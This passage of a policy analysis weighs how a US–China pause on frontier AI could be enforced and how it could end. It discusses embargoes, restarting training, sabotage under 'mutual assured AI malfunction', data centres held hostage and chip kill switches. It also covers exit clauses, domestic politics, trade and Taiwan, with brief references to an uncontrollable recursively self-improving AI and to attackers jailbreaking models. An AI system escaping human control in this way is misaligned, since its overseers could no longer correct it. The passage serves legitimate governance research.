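Cutting off chip supplies would target the violation more directly. China still makes few of its own AI chips, so losing foreign supplies would hurt. But the United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and it can only threaten to cut off chips it still sells. The threat would be stronger under an agreement that allowed sales to monitored data centres in China, because both countries would then have trade to lose. China has less to withhold in return. It could restrict rare earth exports, as it did in 2025, but that would do little to stop the United States from using chips it already has.

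The main weakness of a chip embargo is that it works slowly, because it limits the growth of a hidden stock of chips but leaves the existing ones running. In Gan's example, the follower catches up in 12 months if its computing power keeps growing and in about 15 if it does not. Even an embargo that took full effect on the first day of cheating would therefore gain only about three months, and an actual embargo would begin only after the cheating was discovered. Sanctions are better suited to punishing small violations, or large ones after the fact, than to stopping a breakout in progress.

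### Resuming development

If the leading country discovers a covert project during a pause, it can start training again. Gan's model relies on this response, and the threat is credible only if regaining the lead is worth the added cost and danger of a race. Unlike sanctions, resuming training needs no help from other countries.

A country that keeps to an agreement can lose the ability to respond quickly when the other side breaks it. The United States and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in late 1958 under an informal moratorium. On 1 September 1961 the Soviets began a large series of atmospheric tests, which they had announced only at the last moment. The Americans tested a device underground two weeks later, but were not ready to test in the atmosphere again until April 1962. When the Senate considered the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963, the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it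 on the condition that the United States keep the facilities and resources to resume atmospheric tests promptly.

An AI developer could prepare in a similar way by keeping a training plan, a team and enough chips available. This would shorten the delay before a restart, and Gan's results suggest that each month saved could add about four months to the life of the agreement. But it would also look much like preparation for a breakout. The rival's inspectors would have to accept a frontier laboratory that was always ready to resume training, and the rival's government would want one too.

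A restart is not an attack, so it is less likely than sabotage to lead directly to war. But it brings back the danger the pause was meant to reduce. A rule that any alarm ends the pause would be reckless if there were a 30% chance of a false alarm within three years. A government could instead resume in steps while inspectors investigated, first assembling the team and then allowing a limited training run. Each step would give the other side time to explain itself, but would use up part of the response window.

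### Sabotage: mutual assured AI malfunction

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a great power would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project if it approached superintelligence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now at Meta. They call the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

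MAIM can exist without a treaty, but it could also help enforce one. The threat of sabotage would give a government a reason to accept inspections that could show it was not close to superintelligence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and the secret corruption of models to the destruction of data centres or the chip supply chain.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) sets out the assumptions behind deterrence. A country with sole control of superintelligence could develop weapons that overcame even a nuclear deterrent, and its rivals could not trust a promise not to use them. The most likely route is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does all the research needed to build its successors. This might also produce a system that nobody controlled, so even allies would have reason to worry. The paper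 also assumes that rivals can stop such a project, because frontier data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, most laboratories have weak security, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that stopping the project at the chosen point must actually prevent the development of smarter-than-human AI.

#### Would the threat be credible?

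Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, make a version of Iklé's argument about coin tosses. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that a country loses its AI programme whether it halts the programme itself or suffers an attack on it, so the threat of attack may give a determined racer no reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the racer would still have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, leaving less for research, and might choose less provocative methods. If it kept going despite warnings, others would have better grounds for stronger measures. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to delay a project, but a weaker defence of deterrence, because the racer carries on.

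Other critics doubt that a government would carry out the threat. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that leaders will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence, and argues that it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival to stop activity that looks harmless. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, treats MAIM as an example of the hype about military AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the theory works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and they think there will always be somebody who does not. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that spies and military hackers already prepare to disrupt rivals' technology even when the stakes are low. The tools will therefore probably exist, but a president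 would still have to decide to use them.

Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line and MAIM does not. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but AI research becomes more automated gradually. Hendrycks and Khoja propose intelligence recursion as the line and argue that some ambiguity can help. As an example, they note that American generals have suggested a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and no rival has taken down the power grid. This is weak evidence, since rivals may have had other reasons not to try. A blackout would also be easier to recognise as an attack on the United States than a training run in Guizhou.

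#### Would it be fast enough?

A government can only sabotage a project it has found. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that progress towards superintelligence is harder to observe than the proposal assumes. A sudden advance in methods might leave no sign outside the laboratory. Hendrycks and Khoja report an argument by David Abecassis of MIRI that a recursion could take only days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. They reply that most projections put it at months or years, and that better monitoring could support an earlier red line if those projections were wrong.

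This answer is more persuasive today than it would be after a long pause, because by then a larger stock of chips could make recursive self-improvement much faster. Sabotage might also cause only a short delay, because a cyberattack on a training run does not erase what the researchers have learned, and a model's weights can be copied to another site in advance.

#### Would it be safe?

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but the United States and China both have them. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that nobody knows how escalatory an attack on AI infrastructure would be, or whether AI companies and their scientists would be lawful targets in wartime. The answer may depend on how much the armed forces rely on that infrastructure. The bombing of Osirak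 also suggests that a country that has been attacked may hide its next attempt, which would make an agreement harder to verify.

Critics also fear an attack based on bad intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the race to superintelligence creates this danger with or without their proposal, and that warnings, shared red lines and inspections would reduce it. Governments might indeed attempt sabotage anyway, but a policy of expecting and preparing for sabotage could make officials more likely to order it on weak evidence. By the earlier calculation, half of the alarms might be false.

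The stabilising measures also have a drawback. MAIM requires both countries to leave their data centres somewhat exposed, since heavy protection would look like preparation for a breakout. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends nearly the opposite, making the wider system of AI infrastructure more resilient so that neither side fears that the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming advantage. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* likewise favours resilience, restraint and mutual assurance over threats of preventive war. A country that can survive its rival's breakout has less need to attack quickly. But resilience would give false comfort if no preparation could make superintelligence in a rival's hands survivable, and the disagreement is largely about whether any could.

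A restraint agreement could make MAIM more likely to work, because negotiators would write down the red lines and inspectors would give each government some of the visibility it lacks into the other's projects. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that governments can deliberately increase this visibility and their ability to sabotage each other's projects. But saboteurs could also use what the inspectors learned.

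### Data centres as hostages

Plan A tries to make destroying the other country's computing power quicker and less bloody, an approach it calls "mutually assured compute destruction". The US could put new data centres in Mongolia and China could put new ones in Canada. Each country could also build its chips so that they stop working unless they keep receiving a code from the other. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project explained the reasoning in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026. A kill switch harms nobody directly but might contain a hidden flaw, while relocating the data centres is cruder but harder to get around. If China had to fire missiles at data centres in Northern Virginia, a world war could easily follow, whereas if its troops moved on a site in Mongolia, the Americans there would presumably destroy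 their own chips and leave.

This is the closest the AI proposals come to the punishment Iklé wanted. The violator would lose the data centres it had built during the deal, leaving it worse off than before it cheated. The country that punished it would probably lose its own as well, since the violator would retaliate. Both threats could take effect very quickly, within hours in the case of a kill switch.

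Kokotajlo wants the decision to have serious consequences, so that nobody makes it over something like a tariff. Luisa Rodriguez, the interviewer, raised an objection from Tom Davidson of Forethought. A country under nuclear attack has little left to lose by retaliating, but one that discovers AI cheating might prefer to keep its economy and hope for the best. If the cheating country expects this, the threat won't deter it. In the Plan A scenario, only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37 and the public depends on income from AI-driven growth, so destroying the data centres would be a catastrophe for almost every household.

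Kokotajlo accepts that a government might not carry out its threat to destroy the data centres. In one scenario, the United States has a new president who strongly favours AI, and some American companies say they now see a safe path to superintelligence and go ahead. Other governments are doubtful but not frightened enough to wreck the world economy, so they don't stop the United States. He argues that this would still be better than an uncontrolled race, because several years of slower progress would have passed and the danger would look small enough to tolerate. His argument depends on leaders judging the danger correctly, and he says his greatest concern is that regulators will approve something dangerous. The problem gets worse the longer the deal lasts, because the two economies come to depend more on the data centres, and the race that would follow if nobody destroyed them gets faster.

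The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes Plan A for giving each country the power to destroy the other's computing without procedures for deciding on milder responses. Kokotajlo would handle lesser disputes through ordinary diplomacy. If a Chinese company tried a risky new training method, the United States might object, then threaten tariffs or other controls. He expects the most frightening projects to stop and the less frightening ones to continue. That is plausible for public research, but neither government would know how frightened the other must be to act.

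The host countries might not cooperate either. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations instead of sovereign countries with their own interests. He also doubts that making the data centres vulnerable would necessarily make the arrangement stable. Kokotajlo would choose different hosts if these two refused, and he thinks some countries would welcome the money and influence. They could ask for part ownership, or for the right to see what the machines were doing. But a host could also seize or destroy the data centres on its soil, so a mistake or grievance by one more government could set off the collapse. An American seizure of Chinese property in Canada would also be much bloodier if the Canadians resisted.

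Mutual destruction would also help any covert project that survived it. In the scenario, a hidden stock of 500,000 chips is 0.25% of the world's total in 2029. If the declared stock grew 100-fold by 2033, the hidden share would fall to 0.0025%. If both countries then destroyed everything built since 2029, the hidden share would return to about 0.25%. That is still small, but a government with such a project would lose less than its rival and might be more willing to provoke the destruction.

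Davidson would have the two governments ban new data centres but let developers improve their methods, so there would be no hostages to destroy if the deal collapsed. Each side would then need time to build more capacity before it could race at full speed. Kokotajlo calls this "a very reasonable alternative". He still prefers Plan A, because governments can destroy new chips but can't uninvent new methods, and because he suspects that new kinds of AI are more dangerous than larger numbers of familiar ones.

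## What could end an agreement that neither side has broken?

An AI agreement between the United States and China could end even if both countries obeyed it. It could expire, a new president could withdraw from it, a dispute over tariffs or Taiwan could cause it to collapse, or a country that never signed could catch up in AI.

### Exit and expiry

Finke looked at what earlier agreements on weapons, the climate and the ozone layer say about how they can end. None sets criteria for ending the whole agreement once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly explain how one country may leave early. New START required three months' notice and the Washington Naval Treaty two years. Several let a country leave if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, a condition that is easy to dispute. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many other members still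 don't recognise its departure.

This gap matters more for AI than it did for germ weapons, because most people who want to limit AI expect to lift the limit one day, while nobody planned to legalise germ weapons later. Finke therefore asks what should have to happen before governments raise a cap on training runs, and judges possible conditions by four criteria. Finke ranks accuracy first (the condition tracks the real danger, even when companies try to game it), followed by sovereignty (governments keep control of their own affairs), verifiability (both sides can tell when the condition has been met) and precedent (earlier treaties have used something similar).

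| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the limit stays) | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

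The rating for an absence of incidents seems too favorable. Finke concedes that years without incidents under a limit are weak evidence of what would happen without it, and that someone who wanted to keep the limit could stage an incident. Progress in safety is the most accurate condition, but someone has to define it. Governments could require a model to withstand paid attackers who try to make it produce harmful output. In one public challenge of this kind, several attackers succeeded on all ten test cases within five days. A council of experts could judge the danger instead, but a government might ignore a judgment it disagreed with.

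Finke proposes imposing the limits immediately and settling the conditions later. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the governments couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Finke models this on the Vienna Convention of 1985, which committed its members to research on the ozone layer and led to binding limits two years later.

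If methods improved threefold a year, a cap in FLOP would in effect loosen 243-fold (3^5) in the five years before the organisation reported.

A country could also leave early with four months' notice. Finke bases this period on a scenario in which a third country that has been well behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and begins building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so a signatory that gave notice when construction began could resume training at about the time the third country was ready. Four months is fairly short for an international agreement, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that an earlier study examined.

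A four-month notice period would be too long if the newcomer rented chips in an existing data centre. The notice period also has to protect the other signatory, which would need to be able to restart within that time. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could reach the frontier. But a government that can't leave legally may refuse to sign, or may "suspend" its participation, as Russia did with New START.

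#### Why does a known end date invite a race?

If AI companies are confident that governments won't renew an agreement, they can spend its last year buying chips, hiring researchers and writing training code. All of this might be legal. Each government would see the other's companies doing it and have another reason not to renew. Finke adds that the expiry date gives everyone who wants the limit gone a time to focus their lobbying on.

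An approaching end date also weakens deterrence, because a government caught cheating has less left to lose. In Gan's example of an AI pause, a successful breakout gains 0.7 and getting caught costs 1.5. Suppose that the 1.5 is spread evenly over a five-year agreement, and that a breakout stays equally valuable throughout. If L is the part still to come, cheating is not worthwhile when the chance of discovery is at least:

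0.7 / (0.7 + L)

This is 32% at the start, 70% with a year left, when L is 0.3, and 90% with three months left. Inspections would have to improve just as the growing stock of chips made them harder.

Governments could make expiry less abrupt by deciding on renewal a year or more ahead, or by making the agreement continue unless one side gives notice. They could also raise the cap in steps, as Finke envisages, so that no single date is worth preparing for. These remedies are in tension with Gan's argument for short pauses with a fixed end. A short pause might still work if both governments froze their chip stocks until the last day.

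Chip sales could help keep China in the agreement. If its licences to buy American chips lapsed when it left, China would lose something immediately. The United States would need to face an equivalent loss for leaving, or the arrangement would discourage only China from doing so.

### Domestic politics

An American president can make an international promise in several ways, and a successor can undo any of them.

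| Form | What it takes to make | How a successor could drop it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators voting | Give notice | ABM Treaty |
| Executive agreement approved by Congress | Majorities in both houses | Give notice, though any law behind it stays until Congress repeals it | SALT I interim agreement |
| Executive agreement by the president alone | A signature | Give notice | Paris Agreement |
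| Leaders' understanding | A conversation | Stop observing it | Shenzhen understanding on military AI |

A treaty is harder to make than to leave. President Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty without a Senate vote. When President Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress challenged him in court, and the Supreme Court threw out the case in 1979. The advantage of a treaty is mostly political, since a president who has won over 67 senators has probably also won over some of the other party's future candidates. The Paris climate agreement had no such backing, and the United States joined it under Obama, left under Trump, rejoined under Biden and left again under Trump. According to Finke, no other country has withdrawn from it.

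Congress could try to make it harder for a president to leave an AI agreement, as it did for NATO in 2023. A law passed that year bars presidents from withdrawing from NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, though no court has tested it. Congress may have to be involved in an AI agreement anyway, because a 1961 law forbids presidents to commit the country to militarily significant limits on its armaments without a treaty or legislation. A president might argue that the 1961 law does not apply because a company's data centre is not an armament.

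A successor can also decline to enforce a rule without repealing it. Biden's administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system of chip controls, in January 2025. Trump's administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but formally rescinded it only in November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

Policy can also reverse under a single president. In January 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). In November it made American chips harder for Chinese companies to use abroad. The same week, Trump suggested he might allow sales of the more powerful Blackwell chips in two or three years, Head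 Topics reported.

#### The midterms and public opinion

Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026 and take over in January. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, plans more public hearings on how Nvidia chips reached China (WXXI News, *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security*, 2026). Concern about the chips is bipartisan. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, the committee's Republican chairman and senior Democrat both accused the company's chip business of endangering national security (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

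The new Congress therefore hurts the prospects of an agreement that would give China chips in exchange for restraint. It doesn't clearly hurt the prospects of restraint itself, since at least one Democratic member has called for a pause. Linking restraint to chips would win over chip companies but lose the support of many of the senators needed for a treaty.

Public opinion is more favourable to limits. Most Americans in the polling mentioned earlier wanted superintelligence to wait until it is safe, and Finke finds public support for limits plausible in both the United States and Britain. But voters who favour caution may not favour a deal with China, and pollsters rarely tell them how a pause would affect their pensions. This support might help a president sign an agreement, though it would be less dependable in the third year if nothing had gone wrong and growth had slowed.

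#### How could Chinese policy change?

Xi Jinping faces no election and no independent legislature, so he could probably keep an unpopular agreement longer than an American president could, but he could also abandon one faster. He has a reason to want calm for now, because observers expect him to win a fourth term at the Communist Party's leadership congress in 2027. On 24 November his government announced an investigation into a fourth member of the Politburo, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Xi is 73, and nobody outside the leadership knows what a successor would think about AI.

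Chinese rules can also change by decree. In April the State Council, China's cabinet, issued Decree 835, which lets officials act against people and companies that help carry out foreign measures China considers improper. Khaama Press' *US warns firms on China risks as South Asia watches* reports that the Justice Ministry has already told Chinese organisations not to assist two European Union investigations. Officials could use the same decree against a Chinese company that gave its computing records to American inspectors. Negotiators would want a written exemption, preferably before the first inspection.

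The present arrangement depends on Trump and Xi staying in power. Trump told Xi there would be no problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump has about two years left in office, so a five-year agreement signed in 2027 would outlast his presidency by about three years.

### Chips, tariffs and Taiwan

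The American chip rule of 16 November 2026 shows how a dispute with little or no connection to an AI agreement could affect it. China can't buy the best Nvidia chips, but its companies have rented them in other countries. The rule requires an export licence if the supplier knows that a data centre anywhere will provide a Chinese company with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits it handles in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At 40% of their rated speed, they would pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 38 days.

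The threshold applies across linked data centres, so a company can't avoid it by splitting the work among sites. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), suppliers have 90 days to adapt, and the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. When Bessent, the Treasury secretary, proposes cooperation in the AI dialogue, Chinese officials will know that his department has just helped cut off their companies' supply of chips.

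The day after the announcement, China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of departing from what the two presidents had agreed and promised countermeasures if it persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). China had not directly retaliated by early December. On 24 November the ministry instead extended its suspension of a ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told Bloomberg that China was keeping the chip dispute separate from the trade truce while retaining a "re-escalation switch".

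Other friction has followed. On 25 November the United States announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods, and China reserved the right to respond, as Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reported. The tariff could double if trade talks collapse, according to Martin's *Trump admin warns on rising risks as China rules target supply chains*. On 30 November American agencies warned companies about the risks of doing business in China, a warning China called a smear. The same day, China said it would restrict exports of humanoid robots.

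The trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, and the suspension of the minerals ban on 27 January. The September summit extended the truce by two months in a package that also covered farm goods, coal, tariffs and communication about AI, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026). The AI channel has survived the friction so far, but it restrains neither country and is easy to keep. An agreement that limited either country's best companies would be much more tempting to suspend in a dispute.

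#### Does linkage help?

A government would have more to lose from being caught cheating if it also lost its trade benefits. If trade with the other country is worth 0.5 on Gan's scale, the chance of discovery needed to deter cheating falls from 32% to 0.7 / (2.2 + 0.5), or 26%. But if a trade dispute can also end the AI agreement, and there is a one-in-five chance of such a dispute each year, the agreement has only a 51% chance of lasting three years.

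Negotiators should therefore want the link between trade and AI to run only one way. A party that seriously violated the AI agreement would lose chips or tariff relief, but a tariff dispute would not affect AI inspections. Negotiators could write this into the agreement and set different renewal dates for trade and AI, so that officials weren't bargaining over both at once. China's handling of the November rule is mildly encouraging because it suggests that both governments can keep disputes separate when they want to, though they may be less willing when the chips in dispute determine who could win an AI race.

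Tencent's president said the chip rule "sets everyone back in China", according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. Like earlier chip controls, the rule therefore allows more time to discover cheating. But it also gives up, for nothing in return, a concession that the United States could have offered in exchange for inspections. The United States can still offer to grant licences, since the Commerce Department will consider them case by case, as The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains.

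Taiwan is a harder case. China claims the island and has broken off talks on other subjects because of it, including nuclear talks in 2024. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taipei in August 2022, China suspended climate talks and cancelled several military ones. The climate talks resumed about three months later. If inspectors went home for three months, two years into the pause in Gan's example, they would miss about half the time a cheating follower needed to catch up.

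A blockade of Taiwan or a war over it would interrupt inspections and cut American companies off from their main source of new AI chips. US officials might then no longer accept limits they had negotiated while supplies were growing. No clause in an AI agreement could prevent this. At best, negotiators could arrange for inspectors and automatic monitoring to stay in place during a lesser crisis, when each government would most want to know what the other was training.

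### Third countries and companies

By the estimates given earlier, about 18% of the world's AI computing power is outside the United States and China. That would be about 9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, nearly twice China's stock. American companies presumably own or rent much of it, so an agreement could cover those chips through the companies. But the chips are subject to other governments' laws, and a government that hadn't signed the agreement could let someone else use them.

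An American company that disliked a pause could try moving its researchers and a copy of its model to a country outside the agreement, much as Chinese laboratories have already gone abroad for computing power. Many of those laboratories trained their models on Nvidia chips in Malaysia and Indonesia, according to Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. The Institute for Progress had forecast that rented data centres abroad would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, The Straits Times reported. Since the November rule, some Chinese companies have looked for data centres in Europe and the United States that they could use through local firms with no obvious Chinese ties.

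Nuclear arms control survived even though a few countries stayed out. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and are all thought to have nuclear weapons, yet the treaty still has about 190 members. These three countries' arsenals were too small to threaten the superpowers' ability to retaliate. But during a full pause on AI, a third country with 1% of the world's chips could overtake both superpowers, just as a hidden project could.

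The proposals differ on how to prevent this. Finke would start with China and the NATO countries and have them press others to sign, with the four-month exit as insurance. Plan A's joint control of new chips would give the United States and China leverage over anyone who needed those chips. The MIRI draft would also restrict countries that refused to join. Amodei would begin with democracies, which would leave China outside at first.

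The November rule provides most of the tools needed for any of these. It requires licences for nearly all advanced AI chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt but must report every month. If a data centre refuses to identify its customers, the supplier must assume the worst. The Legal 500 says the Commerce Department may also penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for instance with import restrictions or tougher licensing.

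An agreement could repurpose these controls by supplying chips only to countries that accepted inspections. Tying chips to compliance looks more helpful here than between the US and China, because a country without its own chip industry has much to lose and little power to retaliate. Some countries would resent the arrangement, especially if the superpowers kept the most advanced models for themselves. Its influence would also fade as Huawei and others made better chips, unless China controlled its own exports in the same way. DeepSeek is already training its next flagship model on Huawei hardware, according to people familiar with the matter.

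China called the November rule "economic coercion", as quoted in WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. China would probably object less to a system it helped to run. But the United States would then have to give China a say in where Nvidia sells its chips, even when the buyers are American allies.
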